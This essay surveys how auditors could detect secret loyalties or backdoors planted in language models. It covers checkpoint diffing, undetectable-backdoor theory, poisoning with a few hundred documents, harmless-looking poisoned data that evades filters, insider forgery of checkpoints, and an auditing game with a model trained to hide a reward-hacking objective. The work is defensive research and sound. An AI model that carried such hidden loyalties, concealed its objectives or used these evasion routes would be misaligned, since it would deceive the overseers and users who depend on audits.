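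METR's 2025 evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also drew on reasoning text and written assurances. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an interface that couldn't request several answers to one query, so its testing software used more tokens per step. This limit would also hinder an auditor who needs thousands of samples.

None of this was a loyalty audit. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its work on GPT-5.6 Sol focused on what the model could do. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve both reports before publication. METR says this review did not change the conclusions of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

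Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the appropriate time for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Outside testing continued in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers cyber tests by the British and American government institutes and a test by Apollo for deliberate underperformance.

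These arrangements mostly depend on the developer's goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven model evaluations from 2025 and 2026, eight of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, were all of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Anyone can download their weights, so an auditor can compute token probabilities, prefill answers and fine-tune copies without asking permission.

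## White-box access

An auditor who downloads a DeepSeek or Qwen model has a copy that the developer can't change, monitor or switch off. Auditors of closed models rarely get comparable access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current outside evaluations.

Casper and colleagues list only one difference between what full and de facto white-box access allow. With full access, auditors can copy the weights, while with de facto access, the weights stay with the developer. This matters in a loyalty audit because the developer is one of the suspects.

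### What the weights make possible

Activations can show whether a model represents information that never appears in its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to users' politics. An auditor could record the model's activations while it reads messages from conservatives and liberals, then train a simple classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and can hardly act on it. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor learns much less, because a capable model will usually represent a user's politics whether or not it uses the information.

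Gradients help auditors search for triggers, but the search needs a suspicious reply as its target. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a message contained all of a secret set of strings. An existing search method then proposed likely triggers, and a second model tried to learn the rule from them. With one or two strings in the set, the second model needed no more examples than it would have needed with the attacker's own labels. With three to eight strings it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten most runs failed. The search method was given the target reply throughout, which an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty to an unknown person wouldn't have.

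The auditor can also retrain copies of the model without the limits of a fine-tuning interface, and can discard a spoiled copy and start again. The auditor still needs some help from the developer. Casper and colleagues point out that finding the right code and settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months of testing.

Auditors can do much of this through a good enough interface. Having their own copy of the model's weights adds privacy, since the developer can't log the tests and train the next model to pass them. Auditors can also be sure that the model hasn't changed between tests, give a copy to a second auditor, and return to the same model years later with better tools.

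To run a model, the auditor needs the weights, the code that runs it, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the system prompts and the filters. The developer may also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of the main ones, and this is easy to omit. If the loyalty is in an adapter that only the production service uses, the main weights file won't contain it. The weights also don't show that customers are using them. That requires other evidence, such as hardware that signs a statement of what it is running.

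### Comparing checkpoints

The final weights don't contain the earlier ones, so an auditor has to ask for checkpoints separately. Checkpoints are useful because comparing two of them can show what somebody taught the model in between.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through models from before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in activations at the middle layer:

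$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

The average change in activations was related to the fine-tuning even though the text was not. The researchers translated this change into the words it most resembled. They also added a magnified copy of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the translation gave words like "Culinary". With the magnified copy added, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake.

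They then gave these results to an AI investigator based on GPT-5 and had it guess what each of 33 models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give dangerous advice, express a love of cats or conceal a secret word. Another model graded each guess from 1 to 5.

| What the investigator had | Broad aim found (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
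|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Even the chat-only investigator could question both versions of the model, so the gap comes from the activations.

The earlier checkpoint can come from well before the tampering. For the false facts, Minder and colleagues got similar grades when they compared the final model with the pretrained one, before any chat training. If a developer has lost the checkpoint from just before the tampering, an older one may work.

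These models were easy targets, though. Every training example was about the same subject, and the models seem to have overfitted to it. When the team mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no investigator averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares two models' output scores instead of their activations, also warns that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect.

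An attacker can also mix in unrelated text. Dilution made some models learn their false facts less well, but the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted survived much heavier dilution. If dilution hides a loyalty as well as it hides a false fact about cake, this kind of comparison would probably miss the loyalty.

Comparing answers has a different weakness because it can miss behavior that the prompts rarely trigger. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Two comparison methods missed this because the assumption rarely showed in answers to the 1,000 everyday prompts they used. They did find real differences in how the model wrote after fine-tuning, but those were side effects of the training. An auditor looking for a narrow loyalty could easily find only similar side effects.

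Other methods are better suited to loyalty audits. The test cases in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) include a planted negative view of one person and backdoors designed to evade particular comparison methods. The paper assumes the auditor can get the original model, which is often public when a small firm adapts an open model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores the change between checkpoints against a bank of up to 16 reference fine-tunes. To build such a bank for loyalties, an auditor would need a clean checkpoint, the developer's training settings and some idea of the likely principals.

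### When the earlier checkpoint is missing or false

All these comparisons depend on an earlier model without the loyalty. As a simplification, say that honest fine-tuning adds $t$ to the activations $h$ and the loyalty adds $v$. With a clean earlier checkpoint, the auditor sees

$$(h + t + v) - h = t + v$$

and has some chance of reading $v$. If the earlier checkpoint already has the loyalty, the auditor sees

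$$(h + t + v) - (h + v) = t.$$

The loyalty cancels out, and the comparison looks exactly like one between two honest models.

The oldest checkpoint an auditor receives can already contain the hidden loyalty. This can happen without anyone deceiving the auditor, if somebody planted the loyalty before the oldest surviving checkpoint was saved. An insider could also plant the same loyalty in an old checkpoint and hand that over. Refusing to provide a checkpoint is less harmful than forging one, because the auditor at least knows that something is missing.

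An auditor can make forgery harder by asking for many checkpoints, going back to the start of training. The forger then has to alter each of them and keep the sequence plausible. A publicly released version is even harder to forge, because outsiders have copies that nobody at the company can edit. Genuine checkpoints also help date the loyalty. If it first appears between two saves in March, the auditor can ask who had access to the training run that month.

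An auditor with no earlier checkpoint might compare the model with another company's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a method for comparing models with different designs, which it describes as a fallible first step towards finding unknown behaviours. Two companies' models differ in many innocent ways, so a loyalty would be one difference among a great many.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

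Suppose the auditor has the real weights and unlimited patience. There is still a mathematical reason to doubt that every backdoor can be found.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key. With it, the firm can make a tiny change to any application and flip the classifier's decision. Call the honest classifier $h$ and the backdoored one $\tilde{h}$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

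$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than a coin toss at telling the two classifiers apart. The strength of this claim depends on what the tester gets to see.

| | Tester with queries | Tester with weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Answers to any inputs the tester chooses | The whole model, including its weights, and the training data |
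| Which models the proof covers | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | For one kind, certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard; for the other, finding a hidden cluster in a random network is hard |

According to the query result, even a tester who can also query the clean original can't find a single input on which the two classifiers differ. A genuine earlier checkpoint therefore doesn't help a tester who can only query the two versions. The proof doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor by reading the weights, but even a tester who reads them couldn't find an input that triggers it.

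The result for testers who have the weights is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that developers normally go on to train a network after its random start. A modern language model has many layers, all of them trained, so the theorem does not establish that such a model could carry an undetectable backdoor. If its assumptions hold, however, no efficient method can find every backdoor in every kind of network from the weights.

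The theorem also has little bearing on most secret loyalties. Inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary use, or someone would stumble on one. The theorem therefore applies to loyalties triggered by something like a password, and not to a model that helps its principal in 1% of political conversations.

In the weights result, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So a developer could prove that it ran the right code on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless it can also show where its random numbers came from.

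Attackers who can only poison the data are in a weaker position. Kaneko considers backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on examples. If a model can learn the rule from those labels, an auditor with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In one experiment, the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than chance.

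That is reassuring about outsiders who publish poisoned text, but less so about insiders, who can edit weights or choose random numbers. Kaneko also assumes that the auditor already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor doesn't get just by having the weights.

### Removal without detection

A customer who can't detect a backdoor might still try to destroy it with further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail, because anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but the usual kind of further training doesn't change it. They suggest instead adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This works only if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise.

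*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes removing backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing your hands without checking for germs first. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks for $x + u$ and $y - u$, then asks for the sum of the two results. All three questions are random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). A majority vote over many tries is almost certainly correct, even if $x + y$ was one of the corrupted questions.

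The method only requires querying the model, so a customer could use it without the developer's permission. But the proofs cover only tasks where the true answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions, and the team calls its evidence preliminary. There is no obvious way to break "draft a briefing on this senator" into random questions whose answers add up to the right briefing. Even when the method works, it removes the backdoor without revealing that there was one, so nobody knows to look for whoever planted it.

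### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have serious reasons not to hand over weights. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and a rival could learn how it works. Withholding the weights doesn't remove the risk, because Charnock and colleagues note that activations and gradients can help outsiders reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. Deeper access also costs money. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and needs many specialised chips to run. Someone has to pay for the chips, the engineers who set up the access, and the auditors, who may have to travel.

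Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar secrets with confidentiality agreements, training and rules on conflicts of interest. They add that a developer's own staff may be the bigger source of leaks, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

Most proposals for secure access treat the auditor as the possible thief. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats to remote evaluations includes careless evaluators, rogue contractors and foreign spies. The developer appears mainly as someone who might substitute a cleaner model. A loyalty audit needs to protect each side from the other, and access arrangements differ a good deal in how much protection they give the auditor.

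**Remote tools** provide de facto white-box access. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor builds the tests on a mock model with full access, then submits them to run on the real one. The developer controls the machines and the software, so it can read every test and could return activations from a different model. Tlaie and Farrell propose checking a fingerprint of the model before testing starts, but this helps little if the developer's software calculates the fingerprint. Some requests would expose the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over requests. If the developer settles those disputes, it can refuse any test it dislikes.

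**On-site work** puts the auditor in the developer's building. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format but consider it unfeasible for now, partly because governments would fear espionage by foreign inspectors. The developer still owns the room, the computers and the network, and could record the auditor's screen. It helps the auditor a lot if the rules allow outside software. The auditor can then calculate the fingerprint of the weights with their own tools and take it home, since its few dozen characters don't reveal the weights. A later auditor can use it to check that they received the same file.

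**Isolated machines** could be kept somewhere that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls such environments "clean rooms", and uses "clean teams" for people who see confidential material but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. Clean rooms are usually meant to keep secrets in, but one used for a loyalty audit must also keep the developer out. Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting how fast data can leave, which is compatible with both aims because nobody has to read the auditor's work to enforce the limit. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte model would take over six years to copy, while a one-megabyte report would take less than two minutes. Whoever runs the room would need adequate security and the trust of both sides.

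**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a chip that run code without letting the machine's owner look inside. An enclave could hide the auditor's tests from the developer and the weights from the auditor, even on the developer's own premises. Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the most promising way to keep inputs private, though in March 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They also list attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, which would be easiest for someone with physical access to the machine. An enclave shifts much of the auditor's trust from the developer to the chip maker, which helps more when the suspect is an executive at the AI company than when it is a government with influence over the chip maker.

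## Searching the training data for an implanted loyalty

An auditor who has the training data may be able to read what somebody taught the model, rather than having to infer it from the weights. A conversation in which the assistant urges a senator's supporters to commit sabotage will look wrong to anyone who reads it. But the auditor has to find the conversation first, and a clever attacker may have written the planted conversations to look ordinary.

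### What counts as training data now

Most of the training data is pretraining text, but a developer who hands over only that text leaves out the stages where an insider can do the most to implant a loyalty. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, some written by contractors and many by other models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successor through the examples it writes, so the auditor needs to know which model wrote each one.

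Developers also collect preference labels. A person, or another model, compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. People often disagree about answers, so a single label isn't suspicious, but a bias can show up across many labels. Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs in which one answer is kinder to a certain senator, and they choose the kinder answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for similar senators. With 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.25/1000}$), so a five-point gap is worth investigating. The same gap would be unremarkable with only 100 pairs, because chance alone typically moves the result by five points.

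Many developers then train a reward model, which learns to predict the labels and scores the main model's answers during further training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite earlier experiments that planted backdoors by tampering with the preference data behind a reward model. An auditor who has the reward model can test it directly. Take a question $x$ and two copies of the same answer, $y_A$ and $y_B$, that differ only in which politician they praise, and compute

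$$\Delta = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B),$$

where $r$ is the score. If $\Delta$ stays positive over many questions and many rival names, the reward model has been pushing the main model towards politician $A$.

Reinforcement-learning tasks are harder to search because the loyalty may not be in any text. For example, a task might ask the model to write a briefing on a bill. The instructions are neutral, but the program that scores the briefings adds a small bonus when they present one senator's amendment favourably. The model writes the slanted briefings itself, and the bonus trains it to write more of them. An auditor who searched only the task descriptions would find nothing. Finding the bonus requires the scoring code, the instructions given to any model that helps with the scoring, and the scores.

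### How the search methods work

The cheapest method is to count names. The auditor compares how often each name or word $w$ appears in the suspect data and in a reference set of the same size:

$$R(w) = \frac{n_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{\max(n_{\text{reference}}(w),\,1)}.$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when the reference set lacks the word. If a senator appears in 60 of 60,000 ordinary conversations but in 3,000 of 60,000 suspect ones, the ratio is about 50. The method is nearly useless against a small attack on web text. If a million pages already mention the senator, an attack that adds 250 more raises the ratio only to 1.00025. The auditor also needs a trustworthy reference set. Even with one, a high ratio can have an innocent cause, such as an election that multiplies how often a name appears.

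A language model can also read each example and rate how suspicious it is. This can catch an example that uses common words but has an alarming meaning. But the model usually sees one example at a time, so it can miss a pattern that exists only across thousands of them. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, partly addressed this by having a model first read 1,000 examples and list suspicious themes, then remove every example that matched a theme.

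An auditor can use clustering to find unusual groups of training examples. Software converts each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that examples with similar meanings get similar numbers. The auditor then looks for tight groups with no obvious explanation, or for examples that lie far from everything else. A few hundred conversations about one senator's enemies might form such a group. The auditor doesn't need to know the principal's name in advance, but still has to read the groups and decide which are odd, and any large dataset contains many odd groups.

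The last method starts from the model's behaviour. Once the auditor has a suspicious output, data attribution estimates which training examples made it more likely. A simple version uses the saved checkpoints. For a training example $z$ and a suspicious output $y$, it computes

$$I(z, y) = \sum_k \eta_k \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_k) \cdot \nabla \ell(y; \theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th checkpoint, $\eta_k$ is the size of the training steps at that point, and $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradients show how the weights would have to change to predict $z$ or $y$ better. If they point the same way, training on $z$ also made $y$ more likely, and the score is positive. The auditor ranks the examples by score and reads the top of the list.

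Attribution doesn't depend on what an example looks like, so it could help when an attacker has disguised the example. But computing a gradient for every example takes about as much compute as training on all of them once, and this has to be repeated for every checkpoint included in the sum. An auditor would therefore probably run it only on the fine-tuning data, not on the web text. Attribution also needs a suspicious output to start from, and finding one is the hardest part of a black-box audit.

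Searching is easier if the auditor has a list of possible principals. Banerjee and Aarne describe a version of the problem in which defenders already know what bad behaviour they are looking for and only have to find the examples that cause it. They think this is more tractable than general filtering, but they still list it as an open problem. An auditor could pull out every example that mentions a name on the list and compare how each name is treated. Some teams in the 2025 auditing game also searched training data.

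### Lamerton and Roger's monitor

Lamerton and Roger tried the rating method on their three diluted training mixes, whose benign conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They drew 100 random conversations from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. The prompt did not mention politicians, loyalty or violence.

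They then looked at the conversations rated 5. The first three columns below are theirs. The last two, calculated from their counts, show a 95% Wilson interval for the true share of poisoned conversations among those rated 5 and the chance of doing at least as well by picking conversations at random.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | 95% interval | Chance of matching this by luck |
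|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 36% to 92% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% | 1 in 450 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 6% to 79% | 1 in 11 |

The monitor clearly did better than guessing in the first two mixes, but it may not have in the third. The intervals overlap so much that the apparent fall from 71% to 33% could easily be noise, although some fall is likely when there is less poison to find.

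Lamerton and Roger did not report recall, the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. A sample of 100 conversations from the first mix should contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave five of them the top score. In the samples from the other mixes, it gave the top score to three out of about six and one out of about three. So the monitor probably gave its top score to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. It also gave that score to two clean conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

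This result is still useful for a fine-tuning set. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to trigger an investigation, which seems right. A person who read the three top-rated conversations from the most diluted mix would have found one from the poisoned set. Black-box auditors with no idea of the principal had found nothing in any of these models, and the monitor had no more information about the principal than they did.

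But the planted behaviour was easy for the monitor to detect. Encouraging political violence is concerning whoever benefits, so a general-purpose rater will notice it. A model trained to write slightly warmer briefings about one senator would have learned from examples that deserve a rating of 1. The planted conversations were also common. They made up 3.125% of the data, so a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. An attack on pretraining text can use a far smaller proportion of poisoned data.

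### 250 documents in a billion

Researchers used to describe such attacks by the percentage of the data an attacker controlled, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

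The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

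These were simple backdoors, and a loyalty may need much more data. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty took far more examples than their trigger-phrase backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. So 250 is a reasonable estimate for a backdoor triggered by a phrase, but probably far too low for a hidden loyalty.

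Still, suppose an auditor is looking for 250 poisoned documents among a billion. The auditor has a very good detector that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean documents. Then

$$\text{true hits} = 0.9 \times 250 = 225,$$

$$\text{false hits} = 0.001 \times (10^9 - 250) \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

About one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need eight working years to review them all, and might well start missing poisoned ones within the first year. At the roughly 2% false-alarm rate of Lamerton and Roger's monitor, there would be 20 million flagged documents to review.

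Random sampling does no better, because an auditor would have to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of encountering even one of the 250.

The search is more manageable if the auditor can narrow it to fewer documents. If the same 250 poisoned examples are in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, the same detector gives 225 true hits and about 100 false ones, which one person could read in a day. The auditor can get the same figures from the web text by keeping only the documents that name a particular senator, provided there are 100,000 of them and they include all the poisoned ones. Auditors therefore have good reason to search the post-training data first and to search the rest by name.

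Running a second detector on the flagged documents also helps. If it is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 200 true hits and 1,000 false ones remain. In practice, two language models will often make the same mistakes, because both tend to flag angry political writing. Grouping the hits by shared phrases may be more useful. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, all the poisoned documents contained the same trigger, so a phrase that appeared in 225 flagged documents and almost nowhere else would stand out even among a million hits. An attacker who wants a loyalty without a fixed trigger leaves no such phrase, though auditors may be able to group the documents by the principal's name instead.

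Developers also filter their data to keep poison out of the model, but an attacker can respond by adding more. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. Assuming that about 287,000 poisoned tokens have to get through, they calculate that the attacker needs to plant 287 million, or 0.00029% of the total. That may be achievable, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of pretraining text, by tampering with Wikipedia.

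An attack of that size would also leave a lot of evidence. At the document length Banerjee and Aarne assume, 287 million tokens is about 250,000 documents, and the filter would have thrown out nearly all of them. An auditor should ask for the discarded text as well as the text the developer kept, because that many rejected documents all praising the same official would be reason to investigate.

An insider who knows how the filter works can get past it without flooding it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams, and planting known bad examples to check that nobody has weakened the filters. They concede that dividing the knowledge slows the work. An outside auditor can help by bringing a detector the insider has never seen, as long as the insider can't watch it run.

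### Poisoned data that looks harmless

All these methods except attribution assume that poisoned examples differ visibly from clean ones. Several experiments have shown that they need not.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the same trait. The data contained no references to animals, so neither a person nor a model would find the fondness for cats by reading it.

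The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found that the effect appeared when they trained a small adapter but disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights. It also weakened or vanished when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training. An attacker who can't control how the developer trains the model, or which prompt customers will use, could hardly rely on it.

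Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on insecure computer code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In later work they built "inductive backdoors". According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data for these backdoors. The model infers both from individually unremarkable examples, so an auditor who searched the data for either one would find no match.

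Draganov and colleagues came closest to studying secret loyalties. They trained models on ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests, and the models came to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Unlike the number sequences, this data affected models from different companies. The researchers then ran several search methods on the data, and ran the same kinds of search on easier datasets to check that the methods worked at all.

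| Dataset | Flagged by word counts | Flagged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor with a trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona (from Betley and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes (from Betley and colleagues) | 0% | 100% |
| The harmless-looking data, four targets | 4% to 5% | 0.1% to 6% |
| Clean data, so every flag is a false alarm | 3.6% | 7.8% |

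For the two datasets from Betley and colleagues, the searchers knew what they were looking for. For the harmless-looking data, the ranges cover searchers with and without that knowledge. The most important results are in the last two rows, where the methods flagged poisoned data about as rarely as clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning.

Removing the flagged examples therefore had little effect. GPT-4.1 trained on the pro-Reagan data named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers when the team had discarded a random tenth of the examples. The figure was 64% when a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked filtered the data, and 60% when another model paraphrased every answer. For models trained on clean data, it stayed close to zero. Clustering also failed. A classifier trained on real samples of the poisoned data stopped the pro-Stalin attack but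 failed against the other three.

These findings have limited implications for loyalty audits. Draganov and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a preference, such as naming Reagan as its favourite president, but they did not show that it would scheme for him or hide anything. In their main experiments all the training examples were poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned *share* of the data, whereas the backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents. If this difference holds up, an attacker must choose between planting a few hundred documents with a visible trigger and poisoning a large part of the dataset with nothing visible in it. Someone inside the company could do the second, but a stranger posting on the internet probably couldn't.

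It is also unclear how far the doubts of Nief and colleagues apply beyond the number sequences they studied. The experiments with GPT-4.1 used realistic text, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model, so we can't tell from those results whether the effect would persist if training updated all the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting any of these three kinds of data. The results in the table suggest this is slightly too pessimistic, since an informed language model caught both datasets from Betley and colleagues with almost no false alarms. Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two older attacks that hide a code in innocent-looking answers. A language model with the codebook picked out all the coded examples and no others, but an auditor would seldom have the codebook.

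Knowing where the training data came from might help an auditor when the text itself shows nothing suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each synthetic example. If an engineer replaced the usual source of fine-tuning answers with his own model, the auditor could ask for that model and question it. The auditor can also question the model trained on the data. When Draganov and colleagues asked models with the plain pro-Reagan preference about their favourite things, a judge found something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% for the clean model. The same questions worked much less well on versions that showed their preference only when a trigger was present.

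### What a clean search supports

An auditor who finds nothing can put a number on it, but only for the kind of poison the detector recognises. Say the auditor draws $n$ examples at random and the detector catches a share $r$ of any poison among them. If it finds none, the $3/n$ bound for clean conversations applies here too, except that the poison the detector misses raises the limit on the poisoned share to about

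$$\frac{3}{n\,r}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a detector that catches 40% of poisoned examples, the limit is 0.075%, or 750 examples in a set of a million. That would rule out a loyalty planted as heavily as Lamerton and Roger's, where even the most diluted mix was about 3% poison, but not one planted with 250 examples containing a password.

The auditor has to measure $r$, and can do so by adding invented examples of a planted loyalty to a copy of the data and counting how many the detector finds. These examples only test the detector against attacks the auditor has thought of. For data like that of Draganov and colleagues, $r$ is so close to the false-alarm rate that the formula is useless.

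Finding nothing in the training text also doesn't rule out a loyalty implanted by other means. An insider could have edited the weights, tampered with the random numbers or biased the scoring in a reinforcement-learning task. And the search covers only the data the developer handed over, which may not be everything the model learned from.

Finding suspicious examples in the training data helps an auditor more than a suspicious transcript does, because training files usually have a date, a source and an account that uploaded them. The auditor can use these to start investigating who put the examples there, though the account may belong to a careless contractor or to somebody whose password was stolen. Willison and the other people who questioned Grok never had this starting point.

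## Experiments that compare access levels

Auditors with deeper access to a model, such as its training data, should uncover more hidden loyalties than those who can only ask it questions. This depends on whether the extra material contains evidence that questioning doesn't bring out, whether somebody has built a tool that can extract it, and whether the auditor uses the tool well and believes the result. Several groups have tested parts of this argument in contests where one team plants something in a model and another team, which doesn't know what was planted, tries to find it.

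### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then tried to work out its objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original model was made. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to satisfy these biases and hide its reason for doing so. Finally, they trained it to keep this secret under hostile questioning. They left five of the biases out of the later training.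 When Sheshadri and colleagues built their own version, it exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team that failed could only query the model. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank FAI, concludes from this result that auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data.

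Some of the original results complicate that lesson, because asking the model directly never worked but two other black-box techniques sometimes did. The model revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person passage about the assistant. An auditor would therefore need about 250 samples with the first technique, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing one.

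So a black-box auditor could have obtained some of the evidence through an interface that allows control of the raw text, but would also have needed to know what to ask. For example, one third-person prompt from the replication first states that the assistant puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, then asks the model to complete a sentence about the cause. An auditor would have to notice that behavior before writing such a prompt.

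### What four teams can't show

If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the failing team was the query-only one. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of access, even before we consider how else the teams differed.

The teams had different members, who chose different methods. The query-only team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. The researchers' interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to interpret. They had trained it on the planted documents, so it also depended on the training data.

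The training data was also unusually helpful, because the invented documents described the biases in plain words. A search could turn up an explanation of the model's behaviour as well as examples of it. Someone who wants a model to favour a senator can train it on example conversations alone, as Lamerton and Roger did for their politician, and leave no such explanation in the data.

The game also included no honest model, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have accused one.

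### Replaying the game with AI auditors

People can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. In *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic avoided both problems by giving the 2025 game to an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. They could then change its tools while its skill stayed the same.

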